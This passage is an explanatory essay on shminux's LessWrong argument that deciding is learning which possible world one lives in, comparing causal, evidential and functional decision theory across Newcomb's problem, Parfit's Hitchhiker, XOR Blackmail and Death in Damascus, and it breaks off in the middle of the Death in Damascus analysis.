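# Shminux's account of decisions as learning which world you live in

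## Newcomb's problem and three theories of rational choice

In July 2018 shminux, a user of the philosophy and rationality forum LessWrong who now posts as Shmi, argued in *Decisions are not about changing the world* that when people make decisions, they learn which possible world they live in rather than change the world. He wrote that anyone who accepts this can solve Newcomb's problem and several related puzzles by listing the possible worlds with a probability and a payoff for each, without considering causes or what would have happened otherwise.

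The puzzles belong to decision theory, the study of how someone with given beliefs and goals ought to choose. Most of shminux's examples come from a numbered list of dilemmas in *Functional Decision Theory*. Yudkowsky and Soares (2017) used these dilemmas to argue for a new theory of rational choice over the two established ones. Shminux's essay is largely a reply to that paper, and he thinks all three theories make the puzzles harder than they are.

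The central puzzle is Newcomb's problem, which the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969 and named after the physicist William Newcomb. An agent stands in front of two boxes. The clear one holds $1,000, and the opaque one holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. She may take the opaque box alone ("one-boxing") or both boxes ("two-boxing"). A predictor with a good record has already forecast her choice. It put the million in the opaque box if it forecast one-boxing, left the box empty if it forecast two-boxing, and then went away. The agent knows all of this.

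| | Forecast: one box | Forecast: both boxes |
|---|---|---|
| She takes the opaque box only | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| She takes both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Taking both boxes pays $1,000 more in either column. Decision theorists say that two-boxing *dominates* one-boxing because it does better whatever the predictor has done. Yet most one-boxers leave with a million dollars, and most two-boxers with a thousand. Nozick took the case to show that two principles that had both seemed safe, avoiding dominated options and maximizing expected utility, conflict.

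The expected utility of an act is the value of each possible outcome, weighted by how probable that outcome is if the agent performs the act, and summed:

EU(act) = Σ P(outcome if act) × U(outcome)

All three theories accept this formula but interpret the word "if" differently. In Newcomb's problem, they differ only in the probability they assign to the opaque box being full if she takes one box or if she takes both. Below, dollars stand for utility, and *q* is the predictor's accuracy, which is the same for one-boxers and two-boxers. Yudkowsky and Soares set *q* at 99%.

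### Three readings of "if"

Causal decision theory (CDT) is the view that one should choose the act whose causal effects are best in expectation. The predictor has already filled the box or left it empty, and nothing the agent does now can cause its contents to change. So a CDT agent (someone who follows the theory) takes her probability that the box is full, *p*, and uses the same *p* for both acts:

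- One box: 1,000,000*p*
- Both boxes: 1,001,000*p* + 1,000(1 − *p*) = 1,000,000*p* + 1,000

Two-boxing comes out exactly $1,000 ahead whatever *p* is. The accuracy *q* does not affect the comparison, so even an infallible predictor would not change the answer. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* defends this for the infallible case, arguing that an agent who takes one box is certain to get the million but would still have done better by taking both.

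The predictor's accuracy does affect how much a CDT agent wins. If she understands her own theory, she can work out that she will take both boxes. The predictor can work it out too, so for her *p* is about 1 − *q*, and at 99% accuracy she averages $11,000. Causal decision theorists usually reply that the problem rewards irrationality, and that being poorer than the one-boxers does not make her less rational. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that the predictor reacts only to its forecast of her act, not to how she decides, so she can get rich just by predictably taking one box. That answer works only if one-boxing was open to her in the relevant sense, and what "open to her" could mean for a predictable agent is close to what shminux is disputing.

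According to evidential decision theory (EDT), one should choose the act that would be the best news to learn one had performed. Here "if" means ordinary conditional probability, so the probability of a full box given one-boxing is the probability of both divided by the probability of one-boxing. The box is full with probability *q* given one-boxing and 1 − *q* given two-boxing, since a two-boxer's box is full only when the predictor has erred.

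- One box: 1,000,000*q*
- Both boxes: 1,000,000(1 − *q*) + 1,000

One-boxing has the higher expected payoff when 2,000,000*q* is greater than 1,001,000, or *q* is greater than 0.5005, so the predictor only has to be slightly more accurate than a coin toss. At 99% accuracy, the expected payoff is $990,000 for one-boxing and $11,000 for two-boxing.

EDT gets this result by counting every correlation between the act and the world, and some of those correlations seem to be bad guides to action. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine an agent choosing between a $1 bill and a $100 bill. If we learn that she took the $1, we can infer that she probably had a good reason (perhaps a stranger nearby is buying $1 bills for $1,000). But if she simply took the $1 instead of the $100, she would be $99 poorer. EDT also has a technical problem that recurs in some of the later puzzles. Conditional probability is undefined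 when the condition has probability zero, so an EDT agent who is already certain that she will take both boxes cannot evaluate one-boxing, and she takes both only because she expected to.

Under functional decision theory (FDT), which Yudkowsky and Soares proposed, an agent should choose the output of her decision procedure that gives the best results across every place the procedure is run or predicted. They treat the procedure as a mathematical function, like addition. Two working calculators on opposite sides of the globe will both show 7336 when someone enters 6288 + 1048, and no signal has to pass between them. A good predictor and the agent are related in roughly the same way. To forecast her choice, the predictor must have built some representation of how she decides, whether a mental model, notes on paper or a computer simulation, and the representation gives the same answer as she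 does except where it contains an error. The forecast and the act therefore both depend on the output of the same function, a relation Yudkowsky and Soares call *subjunctive dependence*.

So an FDT agent considers what follows from each possible output of her decision procedure. If it outputs "one box", she takes one box, and with probability *q* the predictor forecast this and filled the opaque box. If it outputs "both", the opaque box is full with probability 1 − *q*. The expected-value calculation is the same as for EDT, so the threshold is also 0.5005.

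An FDT agent reasons differently from an EDT agent. When she weighs her options, she considers only correlations that run through the output of her decision procedure, including the ordinary causal effects of her actions. She ignores coincidental ones. Suppose a calculator in Paris and one in Tokyo both happen to be pink. If the buyer in Paris had picked a green one, the one in Tokyo would still be pink. In Newcomb's problem, the correlation between act and forecast runs through her procedure, so she makes the same choice as the EDT agent. In several of the other dilemmas, they choose differently.

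A natural objection to FDT is that an agent who knows she will one-box is 99% sure that the million is in the box, so she should take the extra thousand as well. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that she cannot consider two-boxing without supposing that her procedure outputs "both", and under that supposition the box is probably empty. When she imagines acting differently, she does not hold a good forecast of her act fixed, and this does not require her to believe that her choice sends anything back in time.

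### What would have happened otherwise

A counterfactual is a claim about what would have happened if something had been different. Suppose a two-boxer has met an infallible predictor and is leaving with $1,000. A causal decision theorist would say that if she had taken only the opaque box, she would have left with nothing, because it was empty, while a functional decision theorist would say that she would have left with $1 million, because the predictor would have foreseen her choice. Both accept that she was always going to take two boxes and that the predictor was always going to know.

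Soares and Fallenstein, in *Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings*, illustrate the difficulty with a program running in a virtual world. Both are deterministic, so the program will select exactly one act. What would happen if it selected another act seems at first to have no definite answer, because the starting state and the rules never produce that event. But a program that chooses by comparing its options needs some way to work out what would happen under each option it doesn't end up taking.

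Each theory therefore needs a rule for constructing the missing case. The usual rule for CDT comes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. The agent draws a graph with a node for each relevant fact and an arrow from each cause to its effects. To evaluate an option, the agent cuts the arrows that lead into the act, sets the act to that option, and recomputes everything downstream of it, leaving the rest alone. The forecast is not downstream of the act, so it does not change. With an infallible predictor, this produces a scenario in which the predictor errs on the very occasion the agent is thinking about. Yudkowsky and Soares consider this the basic flaw in CDT. A causal decision theorist can answer that the scenario is meant only to isolate what the act contributes, not to predict what will happen.

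FDT uses the same graph but cuts it at a different node, one that stands for the output of the agent's decision procedure. The agent sets this node, and both her act and the forecast lie downstream of it. FDT therefore avoids supposing that an infallible predictor errs, but it has to suppose something arguably worse, a logical impossibility. If a function returns "one box" on a given input, it does so as a matter of logic, and a world in which it returns "both" on that input is as impossible as one in which 6288 + 1048 is not 7336. Philosophers call a conditional with an impossible "if" clause a *counterpossible*. In standard logic anything follows from a contradiction, so standard logic cannot distinguish good counterpossibles from bad ones.

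Soares and Fallenstein show how this can make a calculation go wrong. They consider a procedure that rates acts by searching for proofs of the form "if the agent does this, the outcome is that", starting with the best outcome. They apply it to an agent whose program always returns Low, in a world where High is worth 3, Med is worth 2 and Low is worth 1. Because this agent provably never picks Med, it is trivially provable that if the agent picks Med, the outcome is 3. If the search reaches Med before High, it returns Med as the best act. They add that the error does not arise when the agent being evaluated is itself running the search procedure, but they do not regard the general problem as solved.

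Yudkowsky and Soares call the lack of a satisfactory account of counterpossibles the main drawback of FDT relative to CDT. Their formal version of the theory takes the graph of dependencies as given, and they write that working out such a graph from observation is perhaps the largest open problem in the study of FDT. They think the difficulty is technical, not philosophical, since mathematicians reason comfortably about what would follow if an unproved conjecture were false. This seems only partly reassuring, because the mathematicians do not know whether the conjecture is false, whereas an agent who understands her own procedure well may know what it will output.

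EDT needs no cut. An EDT agent conditions on her act as evidence and never asks what would have happened. She therefore doesn't have to consider impossible cases until she becomes certain of what she will do.

Yudkowsky and Soares compare the scenarios an agent constructs to notes on scratch paper. Shminux's possible worlds are also part of an observer's model, each a complete way things might be as far as the observer knows. Neither view requires unrealized worlds to exist. The disagreement is over which scenarios an agent should consider.

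### Acts and policies

So far the agent has faced one decision in one situation. In many of the puzzles, more than one situation is possible, and then it matters whether she is choosing an act or a policy. A policy is a rule for what to do in each situation she might face.

Making both of Newcomb's boxes transparent is enough to separate the two. In this variant, which Yudkowsky and Soares take from Gary Drescher, the predictor puts the million in box B only if it forecasts that the agent, on seeing both boxes full, would leave the $1,000 behind. The agent may see box B full or empty, so her policy has to cover both cases. One policy is to take only box B if it is full and both boxes if it is empty, and another is to take both boxes either way.

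Suppose she sees the million. If she compares acts at that point, taking both boxes pays $1,001,000 and taking one pays $1,000,000, so CDT and EDT agents take both. The predictor predicts this, so these agents almost never see a full box. Comparing policies before she has seen anything gives a different result. If the predictor is 99% accurate, "one box if full, both if empty" is worth 0.99 × 1,000,000 + 0.01 × 1,000, or $990,010. "Both boxes either way" is worth 0.01 × 1,001,000 + 0.99 × 1,000, or $11,000.

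Updateless decision theory (UDT), a relative of FDT, is the view that one should pick the policy that looks best before any evidence arrives, then follow it whatever the evidence turns out to be. Soares and Fallenstein credit one of its main insights to Wei Dai and Yudkowsky, who independently concluded that an agent comparing options should vary the output of its decision algorithm, not the physical act. UDT is close to FDT. Yudkowsky and Soares write their equations in terms of acts, but they note that their preferred version ranges over policies and that the choice makes no difference to the dilemmas in their paper. In the transparent case, their FDT agent leaves the $1,000 even though she can see the million. She uses what she sees to tell which input her procedure is running on, but still asks which output on that input would have served her best, counting the cases in which the predictor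 would have shown her an empty box.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a defender of causal decision theory (CDT) may grant that a rational person who expects to meet Newcomb's predictor should cultivate a disposition to one-box, and still maintain that one-boxing is irrational when the time comes. Yudkowsky and Soares disagree, arguing that if it is rational to bind oneself to an act in advance, it is rational to act as though one had. The defender of CDT is judging the act in its circumstances, while Yudkowsky and Soares are judging the policy that helped bring those circumstances about. The two judgments can rarely diverge when the predictor is good enough, because it would foresee it if someone disposed to one-box were going to take both boxes.

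On this question, shminux is closer to the people who compare policies. He says at the start of his essay that he is not well versed in UDT but thinks his own view is similar.

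## The argument that deciding is a kind of learning

Shminux's argument runs in four steps:

1. Physics leaves no room for an agent who changes the world just by deciding to.
2. So what feels like making a choice is really an update about which possible world is the actual one.
3. So anyone thinking about a decision should compare possible worlds, not acts.
4. People who think this way make better decisions.

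He calls the ability he rules out in the first step "metaphysical free will" and describes it as magical. He writes in *Decisions are not about changing the world* that, as far as anyone knows, people are "(probabilistic) automatons" who think of themselves as agents with free choices. He compares a person to a passenger in an invisible car who keeps correcting her map of what lies ahead as new landscapes appear. The algorithm in her head that predicts the next landscape is often right, so she experiences its predictions as choices and thinks she is driving.

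Shminux admits that this picture is "extremely uncomfortable emotionally", because it turns decision-making into spinning a fake steering wheel. He says people spin it anyway because their built-in algorithm compels them to behave as if they were deciding. He quotes a joke by Ambrose Bierce in which a philosopher protests that hanging is unjust because there is no free will, and an officer agrees that there is none and says that they hang because they must. Shminux calls this the usual compatibilist answer. Compatibilism is the view that free will and determinism can both be true. Most compatibilists would go further than he does here and say that someone who acts on her own reasons really is choosing.

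### Whether physics rules out choosing

One commenter objected that "decide", "act" and "change" have ordinary meanings that involve nothing magical. Cats and driverless cars decide things in this sense, and after a crash, investigators want to know what the driverless car saw and decided. Steering wheels do steer cars, and the commenter asked whether the people who design them are wasting their efforts. On this view, agency is what control systems do. A thermostat is a simple control system that senses the temperature and acts to bring it closer to a target. Experimenters can detect control systems in living things and in some machines, and can show that other things lack them.

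Shminux replied that physics contains no "top-down causation", in which a person's decision would move her particles in ways the laws for particles don't already cover. He added that the more one knows about how a thing works, the less it looks like an agent. Another commenter offered a chess program as a counterexample. Someone can understand the program completely and still be unable to calculate its moves, so she will do best to treat it as something that picks good moves, especially if it plays better than she does.

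The first commenter also argued that if shminux's reasoning rules out agents, it rules out jumbo jets and atoms too, since they are made of parts. Shminux answered with his general view of knowledge, "models all the way down", in which he would replace "true" with "useful" and "exist" with "usefully modeled as". In his view, it is useful to model a car as a car, and an electron passing through two slits as a disturbance in quantum fields rather than a tiny ball. He likewise accepts control systems as a useful model of much behavior that looks like an agent's.

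This reply justifies talking about jumbo jets but weakens the first step of his argument. If usefulness is the standard, a person counts as a driver wherever that model works best, and physics gives no special grounds for rejecting it. His remaining claim, which is how he summarizes his point in the comments, is that modeling decisions as learning is more useful for deciding well than modeling them as changing the world. A further objection is that usefulness depends on truth. If people can steer themselves into better futures, a model that includes this ability is more useful to them than one that doesn't, so we have to know whether they can before we rank the models. Shminux replied that some worlds do hold more utility for an agent than others but that she doesn't control which one she gets, which restates his first step without defending it.

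Shminux's first step does not depend on determinism. He thinks quantum randomness limits how accurate anyone's model of the world can be but is otherwise irrelevant to free will. A commenter went further, arguing that if an event is indeterministic, it need not have happened, so a different outcome was really possible. Shminux answered that "need" is a human concept without a physical counterpart, and that physics has only laws, deterministic or probabilistic. The commenter pointed out that probabilistic laws already imply alternatives, and Shminux declared an impasse.

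The commenter seems to be right about this. If a law gives an atom an even chance of decaying within the hour, both decay and survival are possible under that law. But this does not give anyone control over the outcome. If a random event in the brain tips a decision, shminux says, the underlying quantum mechanics made the choice, not the observer. Another reply to him was that the person just is the whole system, and that if earlier events do not fully determine her decision, its consequences trace back to her and no further. Shminux agreed that this would count as free will if evidence supported it. But so far, he said, whenever people gain the tools to look further, they can trace the consequences further back, and they find no clear boundary, only some inherent randomness in how neurons fire.

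### Two levels of description

Shminux gave the most ground to a commenter who proposed describing one world at two levels. At the low level are exact physical states, and a law *t* takes each state to exactly one next state. At the high level are coarse states such as "the driver is at the junction", and a law *T* gives a set of states that might come next. A function *f* assigns each low-level state to the high-level state it belongs to, and many low-level states can share one high-level state. The two levels are compatible if, for every low-level state *l*,

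f(t(l)) ∈ T(f(l))

After the physics runs forward one step, a coarse description of the result must match one of the results that the high-level law allowed. "At the junction" can lead to "turned left" or "turned right", even though each exact arrangement of particles leads to only one of them. States at each level cause states at the same level, and high-level states do not cause low-level ones.

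Shminux said he had no issue with this, once "useful" replaces "true". He compared it to the laws of heat, which emerge from the behavior of molecules and let us properly say that compressing a gas causes it to heat up. He wrote that an agent's decision causes change in the world she inhabits in the same sense, and called this a flavor of compatibilism. He still rejects the idea that free choice could lead from a single exact physical state to several different high-level outcomes, but the commenter rejected that too.

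This concedes most of what he denies in the title of his essay. Agents' decisions do change the world at the level where there are agents. They don't at the level of particles, but nobody learns anything at that level either, because an observer's map and her corrections to it are as high-level as her choices. So physics gives no reason to prefer "learning" to "changing", and the case for the learning model has to be that it gives better results.

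Philosophers have debated a similar proposal. List (2014), in *Free Will, Determinism, and the Possibility of Doing Otherwise*, separates physical possibility from agential possibility. In a deterministic world, each complete physical state has only one possible future. But the coarser state of an agent and her surroundings is consistent with several futures, so several acts can be open to her. Earlier compatibilists who wanted to keep the ability to do otherwise had to deny either that the past is fixed or that the laws are, which many philosophers find unacceptable, according to *No Easy Compatibilism*. Gebharter (2020), in *Free will as a higher-level phenomenon?*, argues against List using a simple probabilistic model built on assumptions to which List's approach is committed. In this model, physical determinism makes doing otherwise impossible at the level of agents too. If Gebharter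 is right, the several open acts reflect only how coarse the description is, which is close to what shminux already believed.

### Describing and recommending

Shminux told one commenter, "I am not proposing a decision theory." He said that making decisions would require freedom of choice, and that he was only observing how much utility each possible world has for a given observer. Yet he promises better decisions, and he takes up several problems that Yudkowsky and Soares pose as questions about what an agent should do. In one, twins who reason identically do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Shminux writes that they would probably be smart enough to cooperate, "at least after reading this post". When a commenter said that this sounds like a recommendation, he replied that it may feel like recommending, but that nothing in physics corresponds to actually picking one of the possible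 worlds. Another commenter, who wanted algorithms that choose well across many problems, concluded that shminux was interested in something different, but guessed that he also looks for useful advice in everyday life. Shminux replied that of course he does and that he cannot help it.

An automaton can give advice without contradiction, since an essay is one of the things that happen to a reader and may make her more likely to one-box. But it is unclear what Shminux means by "better decisions". If he means better than the same reader would have made without the essay, he is making the kind of claim about what would have happened that he wants to avoid. He could instead mean that people who count worlds end up richer than people who don't. That is a factual claim about two groups, but it gives a reader a reason to start counting worlds only if she can expect the group's results once she joins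 it. She can in Newcomb's problem, because the payoff depends only on what she takes and what the predictor foresees her taking. She can't in general, just as she can't expect to get rich by buying a yacht, even though yacht owners are richer than other people.

An August 2025 LessWrong essay, whose author refers readers to shminux for a related analysis, goes no further than the factual claim. The author wants a philosophy with as few kinds of entity as possible, and so rejects CDT for relying on causal counterfactuals and theories like FDT for relying on logical ones. That leaves either EDT or the view that there is in general no fact about which act by a given agent best achieves a goal. The author is unwilling to endorse EDT just because its rivals fail, but still accepts that decisions can be evaluated in the third person. Some people succeed in business more often than others, their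 success correlates with how they make decisions, and an observer can use this to predict who will do well. The author does not assume that this yields a workable theory for the person deciding, and admits that the failure so far to find an optimal decision theory is questionable evidence that none exists.

This is probably the most consistent version of shminux's position, but it can't accommodate his promise that the model helps its users decide.

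### Worlds that never become actual

For Newcomb's problem with a perfect predictor, shminux lists two possible worlds, one with a one-boxer who gets $1,000,000 and one with a two-boxer who gets $1,000. At most one of them is actual, so at least one line describes something that never happens. Whether that line is a counterfactual depends on how the agent uses it. Counterfactuals are conditionals, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactuals* (2019) notes, and "a two-boxer gets $1,000" is only a description. But suppose the agent is going to one-box. To use that line as a reason for one-boxing, she has to think that she would get $1,000 if she took both boxes, which is a conditional about a world that isn't actual.

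Shminux accepts that people think about counterfactuals. He calls them a feeling of possibility and counts them as part of the observer's mental model at each moment, but he denies that anything outside the model corresponds to them. One commenter replied that something in the model can also be in the world, and that if existing just means being usefully modeled, counterfactuals exist by shminux's own standard. His claim to do without counterfactuals therefore amounts to the more modest one that the only non-actual worlds an agent needs are those she cannot yet rule out.

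*Sketch Validity Criterion for Logical Counterfactuals* proposes a rule along these lines. A logical counterfactual is valid for an agent if it is consistent with what she knows and believes, so that she does not explicitly know it to be false. Until she works out what her decision procedure will output, she can treat both outputs as open and would not need FDT's impossible worlds.

But she can stop being uncertain about what she will choose. Let *r* be her probability that she will one-box. With a perfect predictor, her list contains a world worth $1,000,000 with probability *r* and a world worth $1,000 with probability 1 − *r*. One-boxing compares just as well with two-boxing when *r* is 0.001 as when it is 0.5. When *r* reaches 0, the million-dollar world is no longer on the list, so she has nothing to compare the $1,000 world with.

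Shminux could say that by then the agent has decided and no longer needs the list. This is a fair answer for most people, who usually find out what they will do by finishing their deliberation. It does not help an agent who finds out early. Suppose someone she knows to be infallible tells her in advance that she will take both boxes. Her list then has only one world on it, so she cannot learn by counting it that two-boxing is a mistake, and EDT fails at the same point.

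Defining possibility relative to ignorance also causes a problem after the choice is made. A two-boxer who leaves with $1,000 might want to say that she chose badly, but she no longer considers any world possible in which she one-boxed. World counting lets her say that one-boxers do better than two-boxers, but not that she would have done better by one-boxing. She could restore the one-boxing worlds by setting aside what she knows about her own choice, but then her list of possible worlds would include some she knows aren't actual, and she would need a further rule for which knowledge to set aside.

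### Worlds with different pasts

A commenter on *Decisions are not about changing the world* quoted a passage from *Evidence, Decision and Causality* (2014), in which the philosopher Arif Ahmed defends EDT. The passage is about a case Ahmed calls Betting on the Past. Alice is sure that determinism is true, and she must take one of two bets on a proposition P. P is the proposition that the past was such as to cause her to take Bet 2.

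| | P is true | P is false |
|---|---|---|
| Bet 1 | wins $10 | loses $1 |
| Bet 2 | wins $1 | loses $10 |

Bet 1 is better in both columns, and Alice has no causal influence over the past, so she should take Bet 1 according to CDT. But if she takes it, P is false and she loses a dollar. According to EDT, she should take Bet 2, because then P is certain to be true and she wins a dollar. World counting gives the same result as EDT, because only two of the four cells describe possible worlds.

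Ahmed concludes that Alice should see herself as choosing between worlds that differ in their past as well as their future. Usually the differences in the past are microscopic and nobody cares about them, but in this case Alice has money on them. He prefers to picture decisions as choices between "roads that were separate all along", and thinks it is misleading to picture them as forks in a road.

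This is nearly shminux's picture, except that Ahmed's agent still chooses her road, and Ahmed still has advice for her. So one can compare whole worlds, each with its own past, and still hold that agents make choices. Shminux needs another argument to get from "there are no forks" to "there are no decisions", and the argument from physics does not seem to provide it.

Letting the past vary makes it harder to say which comparisons are fair. When all of an agent's options share a past, it is easier to attribute a difference in outcome to the option. *Decisions: Ontologically Shifting to Determinism* points out that once the pasts differ in ways that matter to the decision, one needs a method for telling whether the worlds are comparable. In the case of the $1 and $100 bills, the worlds in which the agent takes the $1 may look lucrative on a list only because most of them contain the stranger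 who is buying $1 bills. The list alone doesn't separate the stranger's effect on the outcome from the effect of her choice.

Fernandes's *Deliberative Approach to Causation* offers a way to make this distinction without treating causation as basic. On this account, taking an umbrella causes someone to stay dry if and only if her deciding to take it, for the sake of staying dry, is adequate grounds for believing that she will stay dry. Fernandes argues that this also explains why people can control the future and not the past. Shminux dismisses causality as magical and confusing to decision theorists. But if Fernandes is right, causation is a record of which correlations a person can rely on when she acts, which is useful to someone comparing worlds.

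### Beliefs about one's own actions

If deciding is learning, then a belief about what one will do should be like any other belief. The July 2025 LessWrong essay *Are agent-action-dependent beliefs underdetermined by external reality?* defends this conclusion against the view that reality does not settle whether a belief such as "I will go to the beach this evening" is true, because its truth depends on the believer. The essay compares this belief to "it will rain this evening", and to "snow is white" as considered by someone from the tropics who has never seen snow and is on a plane to Murmansk. In each case the believer lacks information that she will soon have. Her belief about the beach can turn out false like the others, because a tsunami closes the beach or because she realizes that she never wanted to go. The essay adds that even worries about free will "evaporate" for anyone who accepts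 shminux's account.

A commenter objected that the problems disappear only if one assumes determinism, and that a rational person believes in determinism because of evidence, not because it makes a problem go away. The author replied that shminux gives separate reasons for determinism, and that the essay's main argument does not depend on it. The second reply is stronger. Shminux doesn't argue for determinism, since his automatons may be probabilistic. The comparison with rain requires only that by the end of the evening there will be a fact about whether she went, and there will be one even if chance settles it.

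In the discussion that followed, the same author took a position that is hard to reconcile with shminux's. The author said that deciding to go to the beach causes the belief that one will go, and that the decision and the belief are distinct. If so, learning what one will do comes after deciding and cannot be the same thing. *Learning can be deciding* starts instead with how one finds things out. One studies the atmosphere to find out whether it will rain in Paris at midnight, but one can find out whether one will blink in the next five seconds just by deciding to blink.

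Shminux could answer that deciding to blink is also a process in the brain, and that the person discovers its result when it finishes. But that process still has to weigh the possible worlds and produce the blink, and CDT, EDT and FDT were meant to answer the question of how it ought to work.

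## Listing possible worlds, from Newcomb's problem to Death in Damascus

One can test shminux's way of working through a puzzle without settling whether deciding is a kind of learning. He handles most of the cases in *Decisions are not about changing the world* the same way, though he never writes the method out as steps:

1. List the worlds the problem might be describing, one for each combination of what the agent does and how everything else stands.
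2. Cross out the combinations that the description makes impossible.
3. Give each remaining world a payoff, and a probability given the kind of agent who lives in it.
4. For each kind of agent, multiply probability by payoff and add up the results.
5. Compare the totals.

Shminux considers it an advantage that this method takes so little thought. He says CDT, EDT and FDT agents get stuck reasoning about their own reasoning, while he and his readers "mindlessly evaluate probability-weighted utilities".

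In Newcomb's problem there are four combinations of act and forecast. If the predictor is perfect, step 2 removes the two-boxer with a full box and the one-boxer with an empty one, leaving only the rich one-boxer and the poor two-boxer. (If the predictor can err, all four worlds remain and the totals are the ones an EDT agent calculates.) The dominance argument for two-boxing compares the two acts while holding the contents of the box fixed, but whether the box is full or empty, step 2 has removed one of the two worlds being compared. A causal decision theorist still wants to include the removed world, to isolate what her act adds.

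The twin Prisoner's Dilemma has the same structure. An agent and her psychological twin sit in separate rooms, and each must cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, each gets $1,000,000. If both defect, each gets $1,000. If they differ, the defector gets $1,001,000 and the cooperator gets nothing. Both know that they reason the same way. A CDT agent notes that she gains $1,000 by defecting whatever her twin does, so she defects. Her twin does too, so each gets $1,000. Shminux lists only two worlds, one where both cooperate and one where both defect, and says that a world where the twins differ is no more possible than one where 1 = 2.

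He calls the detail about separate rooms "meaningless verbal fluff", which seems too quick, because a CDT agent learns from it that her choice cannot cause her twin's, and that is what matters according to her theory. But he is right that it doesn't put any world back on the list. The method also works when the twins aren't exact copies. If the two choices match with probability *m*, cooperators average 1,000,000*m* and defectors average 1,001,000 − 1,000,000*m*, so cooperators do better whenever *m* is above 0.5005, the same threshold as in Newcomb's problem.

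### Counting before the evidence arrives

In Parfit's Hitchhiker, an agent is dying in the desert. A driver offers her a lift into the city if she promises to withdraw $1,000 there and hand it over. The driver can't enforce the promise, but she detects lies with 99% accuracy. Dying would be as bad for the agent as losing $1,000,000. Should the agent pay once she is in the city?

Shminux points out that the problem leaves open how often the driver mistakes an honest promise for a lie, and he assumes that she never does. The totals are then:

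- An agent who would pay always gets the lift and loses $1,000.
- An agent who would not pay dies with probability 0.99 and rides free with probability 0.01, for an expected loss of $990,000.

His assumption makes little difference. If the driver also disbelieved 1% of honest promises, the payer's expected loss would rise to $10,990, still far less than the non-payer's.

CDT and EDT agents refuse to pay. By the time they have to choose, they are already in the city, where paying does nothing for them and would be bad news. If they can foresee this in the desert, they can't honestly promise to pay, and the driver will probably leave them there. FDT agents pay. Shminux gets the same answer as FDT, but only because he totals the payoffs before the trip. Once the agent is in the city, the worlds where the agent died are off the list, and in the remaining worlds an agent who doesn't pay ends up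 $1,000 richer than one who does.

The same thing happens in the transparent version of Newcomb's problem, where the agent can see whether box B holds the million. Shminux grants that taking both boxes would make sense for an agent who saw them full. But agents who would do that almost never see them full, so he returns to the original list of possible worlds and concludes that the word "transparent" adds no information.

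The agent's act can now depend on what she sees, so there are four kinds of agent to compare instead of two. Against a 99% accurate predictor, someone who leaves the $1,000 only when box B is full averages $10 more than someone who always leaves it. The difference is small, but it means that the kinds of agent in step 4 have to be policies rather than acts.

XOR Blackmail shows most clearly how much depends on when one counts the possible worlds. An agent has heard a rumor that her house has termites, which would cost her $1,000,000. An always honest predictor who knows whether the rumor is true sends her a letter demanding $1,000 only if exactly one of two things is true ("XOR" is the logician's term for this): she has no termites and will pay on receiving the letter, or she has termites and will not pay. She receives the letter and must decide whether to pay.

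Let *p* be the chance of termites. Shminux assumes that the predictor is perfect, that everyone who meets the condition gets a letter, and that nobody pays without one. Four worlds are possible:

| Kind of agent | Termites | Letter | Probability | Payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Would pay | Yes | No | *p* | −$1,000,000 |
| Would pay | No | Yes | 1 − *p* | −$1,000 |
| Would refuse | Yes | Yes | *p* | −$1,000,000 |
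| Would refuse | No | No | 1 − *p* | $0 |

The payer's expected loss is 1,000,000*p* + 1,000(1 − *p*), and the refuser's is 1,000,000*p*. Refusing is therefore better by

1,000(1 − *p*)

This is the $1,000 demand times the chance that a payer receives it. Shminux warns that the top row is easy to overlook because no letter appears in it. Payers have termites as often as refusers do, but anyone who leaves out that row will think payers never have them. If *p* is 1% and there are 1,000 owners of each kind, ten houses in each group have termites, and 990 of the payers also receive letters and send $1,000 each.

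An EDT agent who has the letter reasons from the two rows in which a letter arrives. In one she pays, has no termites and loses $1,000. In the other she refuses, has termites and loses $1,000,000. Paying is much better news, so she pays. Yudkowsky and Soares add that she pays even if she knows exactly how she makes decisions. CDT and FDT agents refuse, because neither the act of paying nor a decision procedure that outputs "pay" makes termites less likely.

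Shminux objects that Yudkowsky and Soares get the problem backwards by asking what to do once the letter has come, because the sensible time to analyze it is beforehand. But someone could be holding such a letter, and his five steps don't specify whether she should count the worlds that were possible before it arrived or only those she still considers possible. If she counts only those she still considers possible, she gets EDT's answer. So world counting needs a further rule, to count from before the evidence, which is the central idea of UDT. A commenter told shminux that his approach, so far as it is a decision theory at all, is a variant of UDT.

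The extra rule has a drawback that is easier to see in Yudkowsky and Soares's Mechanical Blackmail dilemma. A blackmailer has a program that will publish a secret, costing the agent $1,000,000, unless the agent wires $1,000 within a day. The blackmailer runs it only if she predicts that the agent will pay. Shminux says that his method handles this case but doesn't work it out. If the blackmailer predicts perfectly, an agent who would pay loses $1,000 and one who would refuse loses nothing, because nobody blackmails her. If there is a probability *e* that the blackmailer wrongly expects a refuser to pay, the refuser's expected loss is 1,000,000*e*, so refusing is better as long as *e* is below one in a thousand. Once the blackmailer has made that mistake and the program is running, the refuser is about to lose $1,000,000 that she could save by paying $1,000. CDT and EDT agents would pay at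 this point. An FDT agent would refuse, and so would someone who follows shminux's count, reasoning that people like her do better on average.

### Death in Damascus

The philosophers Allan Gibbard and William Harper popularized Death in Damascus in 1978. In Yudkowsky and Soares's version, Death keeps an appointment book of people, days and places, which he fills in by perfectly predicting where each person will be. An agent in Damascus meets Death, who tells her he is coming for her tomorrow. She can stay, or flee to Aleppo at a cost of $1,000. She survives if she and Death are in different cities tomorrow, and she values survival at $1,000,000.

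| | Death in Damascus | Death in Aleppo |
|---|---|---|
| She stays | $0 | $1,000,000 |
| She flees | $999,000 | −$1,000 |

Shminux mentions this problem only as another that listing worlds can solve, so this analysis is a reconstruction. Because Death predicts perfectly, step 2 removes both worlds in which she survives. In the two that remain, she either stays and dies, with a payoff of $0, or flees and dies, with a payoff of −$1,000. Staying is better because it avoids the cost of travel. It is also $1,000 better if Death predicts with accuracy *q* whichever city she picks, since she then survives with probability 1 − *q* in either city.

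EDT and FDT agents also stay. *Evidential Decision Theory via Partial Markov Categories* (2023) models the story formally and finds that, according to EDT, one should wait for Death in Damascus, because one can save only the small cost of the trip.

A CDT agent has a harder time. Death has already written in his book, so she uses the same probability *d* that he will be in Damascus for both options:

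- Stay: 1,000,000(1 − *d*)
- Flee: 1,000,000*d* − 1,000

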